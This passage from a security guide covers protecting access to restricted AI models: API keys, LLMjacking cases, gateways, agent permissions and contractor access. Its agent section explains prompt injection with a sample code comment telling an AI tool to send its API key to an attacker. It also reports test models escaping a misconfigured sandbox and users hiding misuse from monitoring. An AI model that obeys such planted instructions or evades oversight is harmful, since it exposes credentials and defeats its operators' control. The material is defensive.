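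Network limits such as IP allowlisting are stronger than an alert for sign-ins from distant places, since thieves can avoid the alert by routing their traffic through a computer near the victim. Travelling engineers must connect through the company's network first, and if that connection fails, all 40 users lose access to the model. The limit has to apply to every request that reaches the provider. If the supplier's login system checks the address only at sign-in, a thief with a stolen token can bypass the check. A stolen token also bypasses a rule that only managed laptops may sign in.

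Device-bound tokens and network limits do not help if malware controls the browser on the engineer's laptop, because the requests then come from the right machine and address. This is the main reason to secure the laptops before the other measures.

### An order of adoption for the supplier

1. On the first day, the supplier bans the use of personal computers for the restricted model. This costs almost nothing if everyone already has a company laptop.
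2. In the first week, it writes the recovery procedure and rehearses it with the help desk, including a call from a colleague who pretends to have lost both keys.
3. It gives hardware keys to the two access administrators, whose accounts can let other people in, and then to the auditor and the 40 named users. Each person registers both keys and tests the spare.
4. Once everyone has two working keys, it switches off passwords, codes and phone prompts for the whole group. Doing this earlier would lock people out and flood the help desk with the very requests that attackers imitate.
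5. In the second month, it restricts which programs can run on the 40 laptops and shortens sessions to 12 hours, starting with five engineers to find out which tools the restrictions break.
6. It then asks the provider whether it can enforce network limits on staff sessions as well as on API requests. If so, the supplier sets up a second connection before turning the limits on, so that one failure does not stop everyone's work.
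7. It adopts device-bound tokens when the provider supports them, and asks about this each time it renews the contract.

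## Protecting API keys, gateways and AI agents

The supplier's three code-scanning pipelines cannot use passkeys, so each proves its identity with a *machine credential*, usually an API key. The supplier has to control each credential from when an administrator creates it until someone cancels it. AI agents, which choose their own actions, also need credentials, and an attacker may be able to trick an agent into misusing them.

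### Creating a key

An API key should work for only one program and one task. The supplier creates the billing scanner's key in the scanner's own project and limits it to the model the scanner uses. If the provider allows it, the supplier also limits the key to the scanner's network address. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google recommends restricting keys by model and by amount of use.

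The administrator also records which program uses the key, who is responsible for it and when it should expire. Without this record, people will be reluctant to cancel the key two years later, because they won't know what would stop working. A script should put the new key straight into storage, because an administrator who copies it by hand may leave it in a chat message or a notes file.

### Where keys leak

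Programmers often type a key into their code for a quick test and forget to remove it, so if they publish the code, they publish the key too. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such mistakes, counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. Over 1.27 million of them were credentials for AI services, an increase of 81%, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. These figures don't show how many of the leaked keys thieves used or whether any gave access to a restricted model.

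Keeping code private isn't enough to protect the API keys and other secrets in it. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret, probably because people are less careful when they expect only colleagues to look. An attacker who takes over one engineer's account can search everything the engineer can read.

AI coding assistants may be adding to the leaks. Code changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for public changes overall. The assistant may not have caused the difference, since people who use it may also work on projects that need more keys. Either way, the supplier can reduce the risk with software that checks each change and blocks any that appear to contain a key before they reach the shared code. The software will occasionally block a harmless change.

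### Fixed keys, secrets managers and short-lived tokens

The simplest machine credential is a long-lived API key, which works until someone cancels it. The supplier can keep such a key in a *secrets manager*, a service that encrypts stored keys and gives them only to approved programs. This keeps the key out of the code, but the program still receives the real key, so a thief who copies it can use it elsewhere.

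With *workload identity*, the program doesn't store a key at all. It gets a short-lived token by proving what it is:

1. The billing scanner starts on a cloud machine, and the cloud platform gives it a signed statement that identifies the program and the account it runs in.
2. The scanner sends this statement to a token service that the model's host trusts.
3. The token service checks the signature and looks up what the scanner may do.
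4. It issues a token that works for one hour and only for that scanner's model.
5. The scanner repeats the process before the hour ends.

| | What it needs | Where it can leak | How long a stolen copy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived API key | Nothing beyond the provider's console | Code, chat messages, logs, settings files, laptops | Until someone cancels it |
| API key in a secrets manager | The manager, and a rule for which programs may read each key | The program's memory and logs, or the manager itself if an intruder gains the right to read it | Until someone cancels it |
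| Short-lived token | A platform that can identify programs, a host that accepts its statements, and accurate rules | The program's memory and logs, or a machine where an intruder can request new tokens | Until it expires, often within an hour |

Amazon's Bedrock service offers long-term and short-term keys for its models. Trend Micro, a security company, describes the long-term keys as a one-click option for people trying the service and recommends short-term ones for production. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) reports that most legitimate programs on Bedrock already use short-lived credentials. An organisation that stops using long-term keys can treat any request made with one as suspicious.

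An intruder with enough permissions can get past both a secrets manager and short-lived tokens. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes intruders who had permission to create tokens. They issued themselves temporary credentials for more powerful accounts, then took other companies' API keys from the victim's secrets manager. The supplier should therefore allow the billing scanner to read only one key and prevent it from creating tokens for any other account.

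Setting up workload identity for three pipelines might take an engineer a week, mostly to write the rules and test what happens when the token service fails. After that, nobody has to replace keys by hand. If the provider accepts only fixed API keys, the supplier can still use a gateway to keep them out of the pipelines.

### How quickly thieves use a key, and how slowly owners cancel it

A thief may use a stolen key within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy servers that held fake Amazon cloud credentials. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from one decoy and within ten seconds tried to use them on Bedrock's cheapest model. Another machine did the same on 3 September, with the same delay. Every attempt failed because the fake credentials carried no permissions. The thief's software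 also looked for the settings files of several AI coding tools, so the laptops of people who use these tools are now a target.

In an earlier experiment, Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* measured how long it took strangers to find and test cloud keys the researchers had deliberately leaked. The average was 17 minutes and the fastest was nine. Both experiments were small and used cloud credentials, so the times for an AI provider's own keys may differ. Still, the results suggest that a company can't rely on noticing a leak before anyone else does.

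Owners are much slower to cancel leaked credentials. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked. The share had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so owners had since cancelled fewer than a tenth of those remaining. The the data covers all kinds of secrets, not only AI keys. GitGuardian says companies leave leaked keys in place because they fear that replacing them will interrupt a working service.

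The supplier can avoid an interruption by letting the old and new keys work at the same time. An administrator creates the new key, switches the pipeline to it, confirms that nothing has used the old key for a day and then cancels it. This routine is only for planned replacements, because a thief could keep using a stolen key during the wait.

A stolen key or session token has, on average, half its life left. If nobody notices the theft, the thief can use a key that the supplier replaces every 90 days for an average of 45 days, and a one-hour token for an average of 30 minutes.

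Replacing keys by hand more often soon becomes time-consuming. Three keys on a 90-day cycle need about 12 replacements a year, or six hours of work at half an hour each. A weekly cycle would cut a key's average remaining life to 3.5 days but would take 78 hours a year. One-hour tokens need over 26,000 replacements a year, so only software can do it.

Even a token that expires after one hour doesn't prevent the first misuse. If a thief needs ten seconds to start using it, a token stolen at a random moment will still work about 99.7% of the time. However, the thief must steal another token when it expires, and loses access if the supplier has by then blocked the route used to steal the first.

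### What happens to stolen access

Criminals often use stolen access to run AI models at the owner's expense, or sell it to people who do, a practice called LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with its incident-response company Mandiant, draws on several cases Mandiant worked on that year. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that some of them were charged over $100,000 in a single day, and that bills reached as much as $1 million before the attackers lost access.

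The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a key for a program's account, a GitHub access token or an employee's session token. One group collected API keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. In several cases, the intruder switched on an AI service that the victim had never used, and the charges appeared on the victim's bill.

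Google also found that some criminals specialise in breaking in while others run resale services, which Google calls "LLM Mixers". One such service, Jet Night, sells unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers of stolen keys made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Jet Night has had several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled the keys, so prompt cancellation seems to disrupt these services.

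#### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an earlier resale business that the security company Pillar observed between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar set up decoys that looked like carelessly exposed AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Scanning software found the systems, and other machines tested them, typically two to eight hours after a public scan. The marketplace silver.inc then sold access to over 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

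The 35,000 sessions were against decoys, so they measure how hard criminals are looking for exposed systems, not how many companies suffered losses. Some may also have been unrelated to silver.inc, because by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign to find servers that connect AI models to tools.

The cause was usually a model server or test system that someone had put on the internet without requiring a login. Cohen and Fogel recommend requiring authentication on every such system, limiting how fast anyone can send requests and checking regularly which systems outsiders can reach. This also concerns user organisations with only hosted access, because an internal chatbot or gateway that holds their API key can expose the model in the same way.

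#### The leaked administrator key

Fortinet, another security company, investigated a theft that depended on one Amazon cloud key. The key never expired and had full administrator powers. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, which reproduces Fortinet's account, the intruder used the key to create a new user, subscribed the victim's account to commercial AI models and ran them at the victim's expense.

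If the key had belonged to a program that could only read files, the intruder could not have done any of this directly. Fortinet advises companies to prefer short-lived credentials and to turn on Bedrock's detailed request logs, which are off by default. Fortinet sells a product that detects such attacks, but neither measure requires it.

A case from May 2026 began in a similar way. CrowdStrike, also a security company, found that an intruder with a long-term cloud key at first could not use the AI models. Shivam (2026) reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that the intruder then obtained temporary credentials and wider permissions, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down. Many of the requests appeared to come from the intruder's own customers.

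All these accounts come from companies that sell security services, and they describe incidents that somebody noticed. They show how the thefts happened and how fast the costs can rise, but not what share of AI customers have been victims.

### When the stolen model is a restricted one

Someone who buys stolen access to a restricted model gets abilities that no legitimate seller would give them, not just a discount on an ordinary model that anyone can buy. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, completed almost all of the advanced attack requests in OpenAI's tests.

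Stolen access also hides the attacker. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) reports that Symantec set up a decoy AI service and captured the instructions of an attack program that relied on other people's models. The program told the model to look for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec pointed out that criminals who use someone else's access stay anonymous and avoid bans on their own accounts.

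The provider would at first attribute such an attack to its approved customer. The supplier could then face a suspended account, an investigation and, under OpenAI's Daybreak terms, uncapped liability for what the thief did. Misuse of an ordinary model can be embarrassing too. Permiso, a cloud-security company, investigated thieves who used stolen model access to run sexual role-play chatbots, and a small share of the conversations involved child sexual exploitation.

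The accounts of LLMjacking mostly concern commercial models that anyone can buy, so these further harms are partly inferred from what restricted models can do. Sugue quotes a similar inference about AI access in general from John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, who warns of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies fail to secure that access.

Restricted models have extra protection because customers need approval to use them. A thief with a stolen cloud key can subscribe the victim to an ordinary model, as in Fortinet's case, but can't approve the victim for Daybreak. This protects an already approved organisation much less, because someone with an owner's credentials could turn on the restricted model for a new project and create a key there. The supplier's two IT administrators already sign in with hardware keys, but the supplier must also make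 sure no program has a key with an owner's powers.

### How far a spending cap limits the loss

With a spending cap, the provider or a gateway refuses further requests once a project has spent a set amount. Suppose each of the supplier's pipelines normally costs $80 a day, and the supplier caps each at $200. The table compares one pipeline's possible bill with and without the cap, assuming a thief spends $100,000 a day, the rate in Google's cases.

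| Stolen credential | Average time it still works | Bill with a $200 daily cap | Bill without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key on a 90-day cycle | 45 days | About $9,000 | $4.5 million |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | Up to $200, or $400 if the cap resets during that time | About $2,100 |

The $4.5 million loss would occur only if nobody noticed the theft for 45 days, which is unlikely with a bill that large. With the cap, though, nobody may notice, because an extra $120 a day looks like normal use in a busy week. A thief who stole an API key on the first day of its cycle could cost the supplier about $18,000 over the full 90 days. If all three keys were in one file and the thief took them all, the total would triple.

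A daily cap of $200 works better than a monthly cap of $6,000. Both allow the same total over a month, but a thief spending $100,000 a day could use up the monthly cap within two hours. The supplier should also test how quickly the cap takes effect. If it relies on hour-old billing data, the thief could spend about $4,200 before it applies, which is 21 times the daily cap. A limit on requests per minute reduces this overshoot.

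The cap will sometimes stop legitimate work. If a major release triples the amount of code to scan, the billing pipeline will need $240 and will stop at $200, before it has finished. The head of product security can raise the cap for that day, after which it automatically returns to $200. A thief can also use up the day's allowance early in the morning and stop the pipeline, though this makes the theft obvious.

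A spending cap limits the bill but not the harm. If a working exploit takes $5 of model use to produce, a $200 daily cap still allows 40 a day. The supplier should therefore also restrict what each key can do. Its pipelines look for flaws and suggest repairs, so their keys don't need access to a model that writes exploits.

### Why a gateway helps

A gateway is a server that holds the organisation's model credentials and passes requests to the provider. Each program gets a *virtual key*, which works only at the gateway. When a billing scanner, for example, sends a request with its virtual key, the gateway checks the scanner's limits, adds the real API key, forwards the request and records it.

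The supplier can then set all caps and permitted models in one place and keep one record of each program's requests. It can cancel the billing scanner's virtual key without changing the provider's keys. If the provider accepts only fixed keys, the pipelines can authenticate to the gateway with one-hour tokens. The gateway also has one fixed network address, which the supplier can register with OpenAI if it wants to use GPT-6 Cyber.

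### Why a gateway concentrates risk

A gateway holds credentials that would otherwise be in several places, so an intruder who takes it over may get them all. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes how this happened to an organisation using LiteLLM, a popular gateway program. The gateway was reachable from the internet, and Microsoft's investigators are highly confident that the attackers probably entered through flaws in its exposed interface.

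Once inside, the attackers could read the gateway's settings, which contained the providers' API keys, the gateway's master key and the login for its database. They used that login to copy database records, which could include more provider keys and the virtual keys of individual programs. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and left themselves a way to return.

The same investigation covered an attack on RAGFlow, a program that lets AI models search an organisation's documents. The attackers altered the program to send them every provider key an administrator entered from then on. A company that replaced its keys before cleaning such a server would give the attackers the new ones.

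Gund and Maniath recommend these precautions:

- Treat the gateway as one of the organisation's most sensitive systems, install security fixes promptly and require a login for every part of it.
- Keep its management pages off the public internet.
- Give each team its own virtual key with a spending limit.
- Keep the providers' keys in a managed secret store and out of the gateway's ordinary settings.
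- Block outgoing connections except to the model providers and other services the gateway needs.

A secret store gives only limited protection to a provider's key. The gateway has to read the key to use it, so an intruder who fully controls the gateway can probably read it too. The store still keeps the key from someone who can see only the settings, and it records when the gateway read the key. Blocking outgoing connections may be more useful, because it makes it harder to send a stolen key anywhere.

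#### Updates that fix flaws and updates that steal keys

In October 2026, LiteLLM's users had reason both to install updates quickly and to be wary of them. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on 15 October that users should install a fix immediately. Eight days later, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) described a release to which attackers had added code that ran whenever Python, the language LiteLLM uses, started up, and stole credentials.

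The supplier can install urgent security fixes the same day, because waiting would leave known flaws open. It can wait a week before installing ordinary releases, which gives other people time to discover any tampering. It can also try each release on a test server that holds only a decoy key, and treat the release as suspect if anyone uses that key.

Attackers are looking for gateways. Decoys run by the cloud-security company Wiz recorded attacks on LiteLLM and on servers that give AI agents their tools, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Amazon's decoys caught attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX to search exposed gateways for API keys, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Google predicts that criminals will "exploit vulnerabilities in model routing middleware",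 which includes gateways (quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, 2026). The Wiz and Amazon decoys were open to the internet, so a gateway that only internal programs can reach should attract far fewer attacks.

#### Whether the supplier should have one

The supplier can connect three pipelines directly, without a gateway, if the provider accepts short-lived tokens and enforces a daily cap on each project. This leaves one less server to protect. If the provider offers only fixed keys, a small gateway is probably worth having, because the pipelines download and run code from many outside packages, any of which could steal a key, while the gateway runs one program that the supplier can isolate.

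The supplier should use such a gateway only for the restricted model. If the company's 600 staff also sent their everyday AI requests through it, many more people and programs would need to reach it. Running it might take an engineer half a day a month, plus a few urgent updates a year. If the gateway fails, all three pipelines stop, but the supplier can usually tolerate a missed night of scanning.

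### AI agents need their own identities

The supplier could let the billing scanner act as an agent that reads the code, runs tests and writes repairs as well as reporting flaws. It would be easiest to run the agent through an engineer's account, but it would then have all of the engineer's permissions, including those it didn't need. Nobody could tell from the logs whether the agent or the engineer had made a change, and the supplier couldn't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the engineer's.

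The agent should instead have its own account, short-lived credentials and a person responsible for it. If the supplier runs several agents, each needs a separate account, for the same reason that the three pipelines have separate keys.

#### Prompt injection

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment. The agent may follow them as though they came from its user, because the model receives its instructions and the content it reads as the same kind of text.

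OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, still rates this as the leading cause of failures in working agents, according to Bharat Threat Feed (2026). The risk is particularly high for a code scanner because it routinely reads outside code. For example, someone could add a comment to a free software library telling any AI tool to send its API key to a certain web address. The agent might notice the trick, but the supplier should design the system to limit the damage if it doesn't.

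#### Keeping keys away from the agent

Keeping keys where an agent can't read them prevents the agent from revealing them. To open a repair request, the billing agent calls a separate program, known as a tool server. The tool server checks whether the agent may take that action, adds the credential, carries out the action and returns only the result. The gateway does the same for the agent's requests to the model.

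Many organisations don't do this. Agents often connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files in public code in 2025. An agent that can read its own settings file can read any secrets in it.

Cohen and Fogel warn that a single exposed tool server may let an attacker read files, copy databases or run commands inside the company. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) recommends treating tool servers as privileged systems that check who is asking and what they may do. The supplier keeps its tool server on the internal network and accepts requests only from the billing agent's account.

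#### Narrow permissions and human approval

An agent needs permission for each kind of action. The tool server has to enforce these limits, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction will ignore any rule that exists only in its prompt. Bharat Threat Feed advises companies to give agents in software pipelines read-only access by default and to require a person's approval before an agent changes anything. The supplier relaxes this slightly by letting the agent write drafts, which have no effect until an engineer accepts them.

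| Action by the billing agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the billing product's code | Allowed |
| Run tests on an isolated network | Allowed |
| Write a draft repair | Allowed |
| Run an exploit on the test network | An engineer approves each run |
| Add a repair to the product | An engineer reviews and approves it |
| Read the company's full list of flaws | Blocked |
| Send data to an outside address, other than model requests through the gateway | Blocked |
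| Create credentials or change permissions | Blocked |

With these rules, the hidden comment in the library would probably fail, because the agent has no key to send and no connection to the attacker's address. The comment could still do some damage, for example by causing the agent to ignore a real flaw or write a repair that introduces a new one. An engineer would have to notice this, so they should see the actual code change and the test results, because the agent's summary may be wrong.

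As with dual authorisation, approval works only if there are few requests. If the agent takes 300 actions a day and four need approval, an engineer who spends ten minutes on each request needs 40 minutes a day. Reviewing all 300 actions this way would take 50 hours a day.

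## Controlling access by contractors and suppliers

Contractors often need the same access as employees, but another company hires them, chooses their laptops and decides when they leave. The software supplier in the example buys services from several such companies, or *vendors*. Six of its 40 named users work for a vendor, and other vendors can reach its laptops or code without a model account. In April 2026, contractor access led to the best-known case of unauthorised use of a restricted model.

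### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed source and documents it had seen. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

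The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. One person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. The group then guessed Mythos Preview's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models, had exposed that format. Bloomberg did not name the company that gave the contractor access.

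Bloomberg's source also said the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The group avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead, so that Anthropic would not notice.

At the time, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond that vendor. Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that these vendors help Anthropic develop its models, so the access did not come through a Glasswing customer.

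A risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August gives more details. It describes an incident that Anthropic learned about from an outside tip in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the report.

| Point | Bloomberg's source in April | Anthropic in August |
|---|---|---|
| Who was involved | Members of a Discord channel, one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
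| How they got in | The contractor's existing access and a guess at the model's location | A flaw that let them obtain an API key |
| How long it lasted | From 7 April, and still continuing when Bloomberg reported it on 21 April | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two of them |
| Other models | Several unreleased ones | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |
| Harm | None intended | No theft of weights, and no access to customer data or core networks |

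The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since the dates and the vendor connection match, but Anthropic's report does not mention the Discord group, and the accounts differ on the method. Both could be right if the contractors' key worked for any model whose name they could guess. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security as saying the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name", though Fry was commenting as an outsider.

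Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then, the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, so a faster response would have made almost no difference. Anthropic could have reduced the exposure much more by noticing earlier or by giving the contractors narrower permissions.

### What applies to a user organisation

The contractors in this case worked for the provider's vendors, which often need access to many models, including unreleased ones with safeguards switched off. A user organisation's contractor usually needs only one model for one task, so narrow permissions should be less inconvenient.

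Vetting is also easier when fewer people have access. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, and Anthropic relied on vendors to vet them. It later acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. The supplier has only six contractors with model accounts, so it can vet each one itself.

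The supplier can control which accounts and keys its own vendors hold, even though it cannot repair a flaw in the provider's platform. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. The same gap can arise between a user organisation's controls and those of any company that works for it. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known, so people without special skill could try them elsewhere.

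### The controls that would have mattered

#### Permission for each model

The system that receives a request should check whether the person or API key making it may use the requested model, and refuse the request if not. This would have stopped a contractor who had only guessed the name of Mythos Preview. It would also have stopped someone with a stolen API key, unless the flaw let them change the key's permissions.

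A hidden address does not provide the same protection, because names follow patterns and appear in code, logs and other companies' data breaches. Underhill recommends unpredictable addresses as one of several measures. They may slow a search, but one person with legitimate access can reveal the address to everyone else.

The supplier sets the list of models for each contractor and leaves new models off it by default. Each time the provider releases a model, an administrator signs in with a contractor's test account and tries to use the new model. The test takes five minutes, and the request should fail.

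#### Individual accounts

A vendor whose staff rotate between clients may ask for one shared login. The supplier should refuse and give each contractor a personal account with a hardware key. A contractor could still enter requests for a friend, but the logs would show whose account sent them. Contractors who use the model through its website do not need API keys and should not receive them.

Contractors also need company laptops. Standard contracts may instead require them to supply their own equipment, as Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* does. A user organisation that copied such a clause would break its own ban on using personal computers for the restricted model. It should ask a lawyer before changing the clause, because some countries treat employer-supplied equipment as a sign that the contractor is really an employee.

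#### Separate environments

A contractor should work in an environment that contains only what the task requires. The supplier could provide a *virtual desktop*, a computer that runs on the supplier's servers and is used over the network. It would contain the billing code, connect to the model, and block file transfers to the contractor's laptop. The contractor could still photograph the screen, but copying a whole product that way would take a long time.

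Someone also has to check that the environment is really separate. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a vendor's test environment had internet access by mistake, although Anthropic had told the models that they had none.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices that Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the environment. The tester should check this setup before every evaluation, tell the model which targets and actions are permitted, and use a monitor that can end the run. Anthropic is preparing similar practices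 for organisations that use Mythos 5. Until it publishes them, the supplier can apply the testers' practices to any vendor that runs the model as an agent.

#### Access that ends with the task

The supplier's procedure for leavers starts with its own personnel system, which doesn't record when a vendor's employee resigns. Contractor access should therefore expire automatically. If the supplier grants access for two weeks at a time and the vendor forgets to report a departure, the account stays open for another week on average. If it grants access for the length of a one-year contract, the average is six months.

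Renewing access for six contractors on two-week grants takes up to 13 hours a year, assuming 156 renewals at five minutes each. The supplier can allow longer grants for long assignments, but no grant should outlast the task.

### A procedure for the supplier's vendors

#### 1. Find out who can reach the model

The membership list of the model's workspace shows which vendor staff have accounts, but the supplier must also look for vendors who can read the model's outputs or who control something that its users or programs depend on.

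| Vendor | What it can reach | What the supplier decides |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration-testing firm | The model, through six named users | Keep the access, but only for assigned products |
| Laptop-support company | Any laptop, because it can install software remotely | Exclude the laptops of people who use or administer the model |
| Cloud company that runs the pipelines | The machines where the pipelines hold their tokens | Keep, because the supplier cannot easily replace it |
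| Documentation agency | Flaw reports in the bug tracker | Remove the access |

The laptop-support company is easy to overlook, but an intruder there could install an infostealer on every named user's laptop at once. For each vendor, the supplier records who is responsible for the relationship, which individuals have access and when their access ends.

#### 2. Decide whether each vendor needs the access

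The supplier asks what work would stop if a vendor lost its access. The documentation agency does not need access, because it can wait until a repair is released to learn what changed in the product. The penetration testers need the model to confirm flaws that the supplier's own engineers cannot confirm.

The supplier must also ask the provider whether contractors are allowed. Daybreak's terms let a customer give access to "its own personnel", and it is unclear whether an outside firm's staff always count. The supplier should get the answer in writing before it gives any contractor an account.

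#### 3. Put the provider's conditions in the vendor's contract

The vendor has not signed the provider's terms, so the supplier has to include the relevant ones in its own contract:

- Only people whom the supplier has approved by name may use the model, and only for the supplier's work.
- The vendor may not give a subcontractor access without the supplier's written consent.
- The vendor reports a named person's departure within one working day.
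- The vendor telephones the supplier within four hours if it suspects misuse or a theft, including a theft of technical details such as account names.
- The supplier may inspect access records and test the vendor's controls.
- The vendor deletes the supplier's code and flaw reports when the task ends.

The vendor's deadline for reporting to the organisation has to be shorter than the organisation's deadline for reporting to its AI supplier. Customers of OpenAI's biology programme, for example, must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If a customer also gave its vendor 24 hours, OpenAI might not hear about a problem until 48 hours after the vendor first suspected it. The requirement to report stolen technical details comes from the Mercor breach, in which apparently minor information helped outsiders find a restricted model.

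A contract can make the vendor pay for misuse by its staff, but the supplier would still be liable to OpenAI. If the loss were $5 million and a ten-person vendor had $1 million of insurance and few assets, the supplier would have to pay most of it. The supplier should therefore check the vendor's insurance and not rely on the contract to make risky access acceptable.

#### 4. Check that the vendor complies

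A questionnaire shows only what the vendor says it does. The supplier can ask how the vendor confirmed the identity and work history of each of the six people, and look at the evidence where privacy law permits. Each month, the supplier can send the vendor the list of active accounts and ask it to confirm that all six still work there and on this project. The supplier can also test whether a contractor's account can open another product's code.

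This might take two days for a new vendor and an hour a month afterwards. A small vendor may pass all these tests without having a security certificate, so the supplier should not reject it for lacking one.

#### 5. Rehearse cutting the vendor off

At a quiet time, the supplier runs a drill in which the penetration-testing firm has reported a break-in. An administrator disables the six accounts, ends their open sessions, shuts down the virtual desktops and cancels any key that the firm's staff could have read. A colleague then tries to get in with a test account that had the same access.

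The supplier times the exercise and notes what stops working. It could aim to finish within 90 minutes, the time Anthropic took in April. If the exercise shows that only the vendor's staff know how to shut down a virtual desktop, the supplier needs to train someone. It should also decide who would finish urgent work, because managers may hesitate to cut off a vendor during an important repair.

### Managed security firms

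A managed security firm looks after the security of many other organisations. If one such firm used a restricted model for 50 clients, each with 120 unrepaired flaws, it would hold details of 6,000 flaws. An intruder who stole them could attack all 50 clients.

#### Keeping clients' work apart

The firm should give each client a separate project, API key and storage area, and list the employees who may use them. A stolen key would then expose only one client, unless it belonged to an administrator with access to them all. Before testing a client's systems, the firm also needs written permission and must confirm that the client owns them. It can ask the client to place a particular file on the server, which at least shows that the client controls it.

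Separation can be awkward when clients use the same software. If the firm finds a flaw in an open-source library while working for one client, 30 others may be exposed. Telling all of them could leak the flaw before a fix exists, but keeping quiet would leave them vulnerable. The firm should agree a rule with its clients in advance, such as reporting the flaw privately to the library's maintainers and warning every affected client when a fix is ready, or sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

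#### Selling results without reselling access

If OpenAI waives Daybreak's ban on resale for a firm that serves clients, the firm must still decide how much control clients have over the model. A client that asks for a review of its payment system is buying a result if the firm's analyst decides what to ask the model. But if the firm's website sends whatever the client types to the model, the client effectively has access that OpenAI never approved.

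A firm's employees could also sell its unused quota. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes traders who deal in unused quotas, and servers that relay customers' requests through accounts that appear legitimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, some resellers charge as little as 10% of the official price for Claude and collect users' prompts and outputs to sell as training data. These reports concern ordinary Claude access, but outputs collected from a restricted model might include clients' unrepaired flaws. The firm can make such sales harder by matching each day's requests to a client's job and setting each project's usage limit close to what the job needs.

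#### Who answers to the provider

If the firm uses the model under its own approval, it is responsible to the provider for everything done with its credentials. The client has no contract with the provider, so the firm's contract with the client needs a clause that makes the client responsible for false statements, such as claiming to own someone else's server. One serious incident could lead the provider to suspend the firm, and all 50 clients would lose the service. Clients should ask what the firm would use instead.

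The client can instead get its own approval and let the firm's analysts work in its account, if the provider allows this. The client then answers to the provider, approves each analyst and keeps the outputs on its own systems. This limits the damage from a break-in at the firm, but the client has to do all the administration. This arrangement suits a company like the supplier better than a small water utility, which may have nobody to approve accounts or read the logs.

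### The cost of excluding contractors

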